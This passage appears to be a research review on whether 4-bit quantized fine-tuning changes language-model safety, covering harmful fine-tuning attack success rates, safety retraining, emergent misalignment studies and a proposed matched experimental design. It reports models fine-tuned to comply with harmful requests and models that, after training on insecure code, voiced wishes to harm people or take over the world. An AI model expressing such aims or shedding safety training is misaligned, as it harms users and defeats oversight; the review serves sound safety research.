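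*Q-resafe* also lists attack success rates for fine-tuned fp16 models. These are the results for training on different numbers of harmful examples:

| Model | Harmful examples | fp16 | 8-bit QLoRA | 4-bit QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama | 50 | 80.0 | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama | 100 | 80.3 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| Gemma | 10 | 42.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Gemma | 50 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 70.7 |
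| Gemma | 100 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

With ten examples, the 4-bit Llama scores 35 points higher than the fp16 one. The 8-bit model already scores 33 points higher than fp16, so going from 8 bits to 4 adds only 2. Rounding error alone should produce most of the increase between 8 and 4 bits, because 4-bit steps are much larger than 8-bit ones.

The fp16 runs therefore probably differed from the QLoRA runs in some other way. Chen and colleagues don't say how they trained the fp16 models, but their design follows Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat in their main experiments. If Chen and colleagues did the same, the comparison changes the training method as well as the precision. The fp16 models' scores for general usefulness are identical to those of the original models before fine-tuning, so they probably don't describe the fine-tuned models. The paper reports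 no fine-tuned fp16 result for ordinary conversation, the case most relevant to well-meaning developers.

A similar pattern appeared without fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama with AWQ and tested it under six sampling settings, since changing these settings can elicit harmful responses from a safe model. Conversion to 8 bits raised the attack success rate by 3 to 16 points over fp16, and conversion to 4 bits added only 1 to 3 more. This is some evidence that the first reduction in precision shifts safety. However, 8-bit conversion hardly changed overall refusal rates in experiments by Agnihotri and colleagues and by Kaya, so other differences, such as the software that ran the quantized models, may have contributed to the increase Chen and colleagues found.

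In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with QLoRA more directly. They trained four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights to answer up to 390 unsafe questions, and tested them on 1,900 others. LoRA and QLoRA made the models similarly unsafe. The average score on four standard tests of general ability fell from 74.7 to 68.5 with LoRA and to 69.9 with QLoRA, although one of the models, Mistral, did worse with QLoRA than with LoRA. If the two methods shared their other settings, these results are evidence against the 4-bit base having a large effect.

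LoRA and QLoRA also responded differently to the amount of data. LoRA training on only one example from each of 13 categories made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe, and Zhang and colleagues rank LoRA as the most data-efficient of the six methods they tested. A small experiment could therefore show a gap between LoRA and QLoRA that disappears with more training examples. In the table above, the gap between fp16 and QLoRA on Gemma similarly shrank from 19 points with 10 examples to 1 point with 100.

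Le made a similar comparison in a short paper, training LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on a GPTQ-quantized version of it, using 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries. The attack success rate was 89.4% at full precision and 83.7% on the quantized base, and the average harmfulness of the answers was almost the same. The percentages match 465 and 435 successes out of 520 prompts. Sampling error in the prompts would rarely produce a gap of 30 successes, but two training runs can easily differ by that much for other reasons. The result counts against the claim that fine-tuning always does more harm on a quantized base, but it doesn't show that quantization protects a model.

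### Safety training on a 4-bit base

Developers may also want to know whether safety training works on a model that is already in 4 bits. *Q-resafe* is mainly a method for doing this:

1. The original model and the quantized model each answer the same prompts.
2. DPO trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers to its own.
3. The software estimates how much each weight matters for safety, from the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, and updates only the highest-ranked ones.

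On the 4-bit Llama, updating the top 60% of weights lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating all the weights lowered it to 1.6% but took almost twice as long. The training method again made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of safety data left a QLoRA model with an attack success rate of 26.9%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 2.4%.

The model could evidently still relearn to refuse with 4-bit weights. After the repair, the 8-bit model scored 1.6% and the 4-bit model 1.8%, both close to the original model's 0.3%, so precision could have had little effect at these levels. The repaired model scored 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, so lower precision may limit how well this method restores safety below 4 bits.

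Zhang and colleagues also tried to make their unsafe models safe again by retraining them on a public dataset of human preferences about safety. On Llama 3.1, LoRA and QLoRA reduced the share of unsafe answers by similar amounts. Their results differed by at most five points for each of the six methods used to make the model unsafe.

Retraining Gemma 2 with either LoRA or QLoRA unexpectedly increased the share of unsafe answers in five of the six cases. A researcher who had used only QLoRA might have blamed the 4-bit base, but the increase also occurred with LoRA. The two methods' increases were usually within six points of each other. In one case, though, LoRA raised the share by 9 points and QLoRA by 27. That gap could be due to the difference in precision or to variation between individual runs.

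### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When they asked the trained models about other subjects, some answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

Emergent misalignment is hard to measure because most answers remain normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The rates are often even lower in open models, so it would be easy to miss an effect of precision or to mistake random variation for one.

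### LoRA rank and 4-bit weights in the FAR.AI study

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, tested whether LoRA's limited capacity causes the broad misalignment. If so, a small adapter would have too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training would instead strengthen a malicious character that the model can already produce, because such a character would write insecure code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, since an adapter with a very low rank would learn too little to change the model's behavior and one with a very high rank could learn the coding skill directly.

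Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models in the original study, at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the larger adapters didn't fit in memory beside an unquantized base model, so Cundy stored the base model in 4 bits for every rank above 192 (208, 224, 256, 384 and 512).

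The rise, the peak and the first part of the decline in misalignment all occur in the 13 ranks up to 192, so the switch to 4 bits can't have caused them. Above 192, the runs use both a higher rank and a 4-bit base, and either could explain lower misalignment there. Cundy also found that some misalignment remained at high ranks and treated this as evidence that limited capacity is not the only cause. That evidence is harder to interpret if it comes mainly from the 4-bit runs.

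The runs at ranks 192 and 208 offer a rough check on the effect of precision, because the rank grows by only 8% while the base model goes from unquantized to 4 bits. A sudden change in misalignment between them would suggest that precision was the cause, though it would have to be large to stand out from the noise. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, which suggests that the switch to 4 bits did little to impair learning of the coding task, but the switch could still have affected misalignment.

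The peak is also uncertain. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Cundy counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model also rated it coherent. The models that learned the task best replied with code snippets more often, and the judge tended to rate these as incoherent. This filter could have lowered the measured misalignment at high ranks regardless of precision.

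### A QLoRA replication that answered with code

In the blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, an independent researcher tried to reproduce the effect in the same 32-billion-weight model using QLoRA. The researcher trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked 85 questions 25 times each.

| Model | Answers judged misaligned | Answers written as code |
|---|---|---|
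| Trained on insecure code | 18% | 57% |
| Trained on secure code | 12% | 54% |
| Not fine-tuned | 3% | 0.3% |

Most of the trained models' answers were computer programs. For example, when asked how to make a quick buck, one model wrote a web application. The judge often rated these programs as misaligned because they contained security flaws. After the researcher removed the code answers, most of the difference between the insecure and secure models disappeared.

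The researcher suggests that 4-bit quantization changed the gradients and suppressed the broader change in behavior, but did not train a 16-bit model to test this. The code answers probably don't depend on 4-bit weights. They were almost as common after training on secure code, and Cundy also saw them in a series of runs that mostly used an unquantized base model.

The blog post also suggests that the effect may require full fine-tuning, which would explain why an adapter failed to produce it. That doesn't fit the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues also used LoRA, according to Cundy and to Schreiber and Goldstein. Schreiber and Goldstein give the same rank of 32 and scaling constant of 64 that the replication used, and the blog post describes these as the original paper's exact settings. The original open-model runs do seem to have used an unquantized base, as the researcher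 says, so precision remains a difference between the two experiments.

The replication might have missed a weak effect in any case. About 43% of the insecure model's 2,125 answers, or roughly 900, were not code. If 2% of those were misaligned, which is close to the average rate Cundy found, there would be only about 18 misaligned answers, spread over 85 questions.

The adapter's number format could matter too. The replication used bfloat16 and a learning rate of 0.00001, but the blog post doesn't say whether the adapter weights were stored in bfloat16 or only the arithmetic used it. The researcher trained with TRL, and if that version converts adapters to bfloat16, a full Adam step of 0.00001 could not change any adapter weight larger than about 0.005. The 16-bit updates would cause this, so it would also happen with a 16-bit base model and the same adapter format.

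### Why only two of 12 open models showed the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on secure and insecure code, usually with two random seeds, and scored its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings for alignment, from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, were significantly less aligned with both seeds after training on insecure code.

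The paper doesn't give the number format of the base weights or the adapters, so its low success rate isn't evidence that 4-bit weights suppress the effect or that the effect is rare at 16 bits.

The results suggest other explanations for a failed replication. One is model size. No model with fewer than 70 billion weights showed the effect consistently, so a weak result in a 32-billion-weight model would be unsurprising at any precision. Another is the random seed. In Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 0.99 points with one seed, just short of statistical significance, and by 2.06 points with the other. Three of the models showed a significant effect with only one of their two seeds. One QLoRA run and one LoRA run could therefore differ as much as these two seeds did, even if precision had no effect.

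The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during each run of about 40 steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the models trained on secure and insecure code were about equally aligned until step 8. By then, the model trained on insecure code had learned at least 93% of the coding task, and its alignment fell sharply afterward. If a change in precision slowed or sped up training by a few steps, a test near step 8 could give a different result even if the final models were equally misaligned.

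A lower learning rate also weakened emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the alignment gap between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the insecure model kept 97.7% of its coding performance. In full fine-tuning without master weights, lost updates could reduce emergent misalignment in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

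### A rapid recovery caused by longer answers

A change in the data can also look like a sudden change in alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Training on the risky advice made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again.

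The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again. The difference in length, rather than a property of the model, had therefore caused most of the rapid recovery. A study that compared precisions on the original data could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how precision affects recovery.

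### Which results show a precision effect?

The clearest evidence is in *Q-resafe*, where models lost safety below 4 bits with every method that Chen and colleagues tested. Their results also suggest a small difference between 8 and 4 bits. The ICML paper reports a large difference between quantized and full-precision models, but comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Le found similar or slightly better safety with a quantized base. These results are consistent with an effect at 4 bits that depends on the model, the data or the quantization method.

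The studies of emergent misalignment neither show a precision effect nor rule one out. Cundy changed rank and precision together above rank 192, the QLoRA replication had no 16-bit run, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not report a number format.

Researchers also have to separate any effect of 4-bit fine-tuning from those of ordinary training choices, which can be larger. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. If researchers tune a QLoRA run and a 16-bit run separately, those choices alone could produce a gap of ten percentage points in unsafe answers.

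## How should a study of safety training control for precision?

To find out whether 4-bit weights change the effect of safety training, researchers have to run the same training at 4 and 16 bits and test each base model beforehand. Rounding alone can move a safety score, so a comparison of the trained models would mix that shift with the effect of training. The quantity to estimate is a difference in differences:

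(16-bit score after training − 16-bit score before) − (4-bit score after training − 4-bit score before).

No published study appears to have estimated it with a full set of matched runs. The runs proposed below are therefore new, though many of the rules for testing and statistics come from published recommendations.

### The runs and what they separate

The design compares three base models before and after safety training. The scores in this table are invented and give the percentage of safe answers to 500 harmful requests.

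| Base model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, 16 bits | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Weights rounded to NF4, 4 bits | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| NF4 weights expanded to 16 bits | 40 | 51 | 11 |

Training added 18 points at 16 bits and 10 at 4 bits, so the difference in differences is 8 points. The trained models differ by 10 points, but they already differed by 2 before training.

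The expanded model helps to explain the 8-point difference. Software makes it by converting the NF4 codes back to 16-bit numbers once and saving the result as an ordinary 16-bit model. QLoRA calculates with the same values, so the expanded model has the shifted starting point of a 4-bit base but not its storage format or special software. In the example it gained 11 points, so the starting point would account for 7 of the 8 points and other numerical differences for 1. A larger gap between the 4-bit and expanded runs would suggest a software difference, such as a library that stores adapters in bf16 only when it detects a quantized base. Comparing the two models before training also checks the conversion, since their scores should be almost the same.

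The training examples, their order, and the adapter's rank and starting values should be the same in every run. The adapter should stay in fp32 throughout so that updates lost to rounding don't add a second precision effect. Researchers should check its format after training starts, because some library versions change it.

A placebo run, which trains the model on data without safety content, can show whether the training process itself changes the safety score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to ordinary instructions. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers, so the content of the data caused most of the safety loss. They loaded every model in 4 bits for training, so their control can't show the effect of precision. Running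 the control in both 4-bit and higher precision would show that effect.

A study that trains all the weights needs different runs, because QLoRA never updates its 4-bit weights. The main comparison is between a run with fp32 master weights and a run with direct bf16 updates, both starting from the same original model. Both runs have the same score before training, so the difference in differences is just the difference between the two trained models' scores. A third run could start from the expanded 4-bit weights, also with fp32 master weights, to separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of lost updates.

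When scores are near 0% or 100%, equal shifts in two models' preference for refusing can change their percentages by very different amounts. In such cases, researchers should also calculate the difference in differences in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of safe answers.

### A learning-rate search for each precision

A badly chosen learning rate can produce a difference as large as the one under study. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for judging whether prompts are safe. For one LoRA model, halving the planned learning rate raised the score by 1.67 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 5.82 points. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several variants of LoRA performed about equally well once each had a suitable learning rate, although one needed a rate less than a tenth of standard LoRA's.

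The best learning rate may also differ between 4-bit and 16-bit bases. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a rate of 0.0001 for QLoRA and explains that the model needed the higher rate to learn despite quantization noise. Tuning the rate separately for each base lets each perform well, but the final comparison then varies both the learning rate and the precision. Researchers can solve this problem by trying the same set of rates on every base, then comparing the bases at their best rates and at each shared rate. If the 4-bit run does worse at every rate, the choice of learning rate can't explain the difference.

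A search for the best learning rate should continue until the loss gets worse on both sides of it. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) searched separately for QLoRA and full fine-tuning and chose the rates with the lowest training loss. For its main task, it selected the highest of three rates for QLoRA and the lower of two for full fine-tuning. Both choices were at the edge of the range tested, so better rates may lie outside it.

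Researchers should choose the learning rate by its loss on held-out examples from the safety training data, not by the safety score they plan to report, because choosing the best safety score would favor runs that scored well by chance. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends choosing the settings for ordinary fine-tuning by how well the model performs the task it is learning.

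For full fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues developed a cheaper search from their work on precision and learning rates. It has three steps:

1. Run the training text through all the blocks except the last, and save the outputs.
2. Train only the last block at each candidate rate, reusing those outputs.
3. Divide the best rate by the number of blocks in the full model if training uses fp32 master weights, or by the square root of that number if it updates bf16 weights directly.

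On a model with 6.7 billion weights, a variant of the search that tried five learning rates in a single pass took about half as many processor hours as one full training run. The best rates for the last block were 0.00024 with master weights and 0.00035 without, a ratio of only 1.4. After the rule was used to scale them to all 32 blocks, the rates differed by a factor of eight. Applying the wrong rule could therefore ruin a comparison even if the search went well. LoRA needs its own search because its best rate in fp32 fell more slowly as the number of blocks increased.

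### Equal steps and equal training loss

Precision can change how fast a model learns as well as what it learns, so researchers should compare 16-bit and 4-bit runs at the same step and at the same training loss. Suppose the 16-bit run gives 60% safe answers after 200 steps and the 4-bit run gives 50%. By step 260, the 4-bit run has reached the loss that the 16-bit run had at step 200. If it then gives 60% safe answers, the 4-bit base mainly slowed learning. If it still gives 50%, the models predict the training examples equally well but differ in their safety behavior.

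The comparison at equal steps should be the main result, because it shows what happens when a developer changes only the precision. A comparison at equal loss is harder to interpret, because rounding can raise the loss by making the model worse at predicting text in general, and a 4-bit run may never reach the lowest loss of the 16-bit run. Measuring the loss on a fixed sample of training examples at least prevents differences between batches from affecting the comparison.

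### Crossing training precision with test precision

Several researchers recommend testing the version of the model that people will use. Gao and Gao advise testing the served copy instead of the fp32 master weights. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* recommends using the same quantization settings for fine-tuning and evaluation, because refusals returned in R1-1776. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, recommends testing refusals with the exact software and settings that will serve the model, and checking quantization before anything else.

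Matching the two precisions gives the right score for a deployed model, but it can't show whether a difference arose in training or in testing. Researchers can separate these by testing every adapter on both bases. These invented scores extend the earlier example, with the gain over the untrained base in parentheses:

| Training | Tested on the 16-bit base | Tested on the 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|
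| None | 42 | 40 |
| Adapter trained on the 16-bit base | 60 (+18) | 52 (+12) |
| Adapter trained on the 4-bit base | 58 (+16) | 50 (+10) |

Testing on the 4-bit base lowers the gain by 6 points for both adapters, and training on it lowers the gain by 2. Most of the 8-point difference in this example would therefore come from running the model in 4 bits. If the product runs in 4 bits, training on a 16-bit base would recover only 2 of those points.

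Real results may be harder to interpret, because an adapter trained on a 4-bit base may learn to correct that base's rounding errors, and those corrections would be wrong for the original weights. If both adapters do worse on the base they were not trained on, the mismatch between adapter and base is probably the cause.

### When to test

Tests should be most frequent at the start of training, when a change of data can briefly weaken existing abilities. One reasonable schedule is to test before training, after steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and then every 25 steps.

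Widely spaced tests can understate a temporary drop. In the 20-task experiment by De Lange and colleagues, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 0.5% when they tested after every step and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps. To make frequent testing practical, they used only 1,000 test images per task. Language model researchers could use a small fixed set of questions at most checkpoints and a larger set before and after training and wherever the small set shows a drop. Retesting these drops with the larger set is important because a long series of small tests will often contain a false drop.

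### Separate scores for ability, format and safety

A safety score can change because the model has become less coherent or started answering in a different format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained chat models on science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the Qwen models then answered safety questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, labeled many of these answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for the 4-billion-weight model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-weight model. The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of answers alongside their safety, since meaningless answers tend to have high perplexity.

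They also found that the choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A precision study should therefore use at least two safety tests. It should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. It also needs tests of ordinary skills that the safety training did not target.

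The judge's errors can themselves depend on precision. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) writes this as

measured change = true change + change in the measurement error.

Suppose a 16-bit and a 4-bit model both refuse 80% of harmful requests, but in slightly different words. If a keyword detector recognizes 90% of the first model's refusals and 85% of the second's, the measured refusal rates will be 72% and 68%, a 4-point gap caused entirely by the detector.

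To correct for such errors, people can label a random sample of answers from every run without knowing which model wrote them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* calibrated its safety scores against two human annotators. It estimated that 4-bit quantization raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points with Llama Guard as the judge and 3.0 points with WildGuard. These figures come from finished models with fewer than 2 billion weights, not from safety training on a 4-bit base, but they suggest that the effects may be small enough for judge errors to matter.

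### How many questions and training runs?

A score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference in differences combines four such scores. If each comes from a different set of questions, their variances add, and the standard error doubles to about 4.5 points. The 8-point difference in the example would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 17, which includes zero.

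It is much easier to show that safety training works than to show that precision changes how well it works. With the same four scores, the average gain from training has a standard error of 2.2 points, half that of the difference between the gains. The difference is also likely to be smaller than the average gain. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that when the standard error doubles, researchers need four times as much data to detect an effect of the same size. If the effect is also half as large, they need 16 times as much.

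Using the same questions in every test reduces the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question because they tend to find the same questions hard. For each question, researchers can score a safe answer as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, and calculate

*d* = (16-bit after − 16-bit before) − (4-bit after − 4-bit before).

The average of *d* is the difference in differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √500. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.5 to 3.2 points. *Compress and Forget* (2026) paired results this way for finished models, using identical trials at 16, 8 and 4 bits. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to studies with more than two models.

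Pairing the questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found among models trained with five random seeds, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Suppose the safety gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows how this affects the 8-point estimate, assuming that extra seeds reduce only the variation between runs. This assumption is cautious because extra seeds would also average out some of the noise in the answers.

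| Runs per precision | Questions | Variation between runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, different in each test | ignored | 4.5 | −1 to 17 |
| 1 | 500, same in each test | ignored | 3.2 | 2 to 14 |
| 1 | 500, same in each test | included | 5.3 | −2 to 18 |
| 5 | 500, same in each test | included | 3.7 | 1 to 15 |
| 5 | 2,000, same in each test | included | 2.5 | 3 to 13 |

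The result in the second row applies only to those two trained models, however convincing it looks. A new pair of runs could easily give a different result. Using five runs per precision makes the result more general. Beyond five runs, adding questions helps more than adding runs.

By the same formula, a study would need about 1,600 paired questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, even if training runs did not vary. Near-duplicate questions add less information than the formula assumes. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Safety tests that rephrase the same request have this problem too, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

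A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that precision has no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets a margin in advance, equal to the smallest difference that would matter, and calls two models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Even the largest design in the table could not show equivalence with a 3-point margin, because its 90% interval extends about 4 points on each side of the estimate and would cross the margin even if the estimate were zero.

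The same paper also tested two deliberately weakened versions of a model to check that its method could detect known damage. The method detected the damage in both and ranked them correctly, although the damage was about twice as large as earlier measurements had predicted. A precision study could use a 3-bit or 2-bit base in the same way, since fine-tuning on such bases clearly reduces safety. If the study finds no effect at 2 bits, then finding none at 4 bits is only weak evidence that 4-bit precision has no effect.

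### Numerical variation during inference

Testing the same weights twice can give different answers, even if the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can change with the hardware and the number of requests the software processes together. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

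*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on 30 AIME problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points in bf16 and did not vary in fp32. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation in bf16 was only 1.0 points, because changes to individual answers mostly canceled out.

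Changing between 16-bit formats has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights in bf16 and fp16 and got different text on 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of GSM8K answers switched between right and wrong. But different text doesn't always change the result. On a programming test, the same model wrote identical programs in both formats for only 26% of the problems, but for 98% of them, both programs passed or both failed.

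Refusals seem to vary less than long calculations. In repeated runs of one safety test, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 12–58% of responses were identical, but just 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes in small models' behavior under different batch settings and judged only 17 to be real. In a later test of 55 unstable cases, 22 changed their label with ordinary software and none did with software that gives the same result at every batch size.

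The main danger in a precision study is running the 4-bit and 16-bit models on different hardware or in different batches. Where possible, every model should use the same processor type, batch size and inference program. Comparing the untrained 4-bit model with its expanded 16-bit copy then gives an estimate of the remaining software effect, because both have the same weights. Repeating one of these tests unchanged shows how much the score varies on its own.

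Yuan and colleagues suggest either sampling several answers per question and reporting error bars, or using fp32 if generating only one. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior. Sampling several answers at the temperature users will encounter follows both recommendations and reduces the risk of misjudging individual requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

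### What to report

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard errors and the paired differences between models. Yuan and colleagues add average answer length. A study of precision should also report:

- the formats of the base weights, the trainable weights, the arithmetic and the tested copy, including the 4-bit block size and whether double quantization was on;
- every learning rate tried on each base, and the rule for choosing one;
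- the scores of each base before training, at every precision used for testing;
- the number of training runs per precision, with the result of each one;
- the difference in differences at equal steps and at equal training loss;
- separate scores for safety, ability and answer format, and the judge's error rate at each precision;
- the processor type, batch size, sampling temperature and software versions.

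### A cheaper design

A team that can afford 16-bit training only on a small model can run the full design there and use a reduced version on the large model:

1. Train the small model from all three bases with five seeds each, for a total of 15 runs after the learning-rate search. If possible, repeat the comparison on a second small model of a different size to see whether the effect grows or shrinks.
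2. Test the large model's original 16-bit weights before training. This takes less memory than training and shows how far rounding shifted the starting score.
3. Train the large model on two differently rounded bases, such as NF4 and FP4, or NF4 and 8 bits if the 8-bit model fits in memory. A clear difference between them would show that the choice of rounding affects the outcome. Similar results would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because both bases contain rounding errors.
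4. If some settings fit in memory only at 4 bits, as in FAR.AI's study of LoRA rank, run at least one of the smaller settings at both precisions.

The small model can also narrow the learning-rate search. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA rate stayed near 0.001 for models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights in two families. That result is about training loss, and other experiments found that rates of 0.0005 and above damaged reasoning, so the team should check the large model's abilities at the chosen rate.

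The small model is a poor substitute if it lacks the behavior under study. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code consistently caused emergent misalignment in only two of the largest open models. If insecure code has no such effect on a small model at either precision, the comparison provides little evidence about how precision affects a large one.
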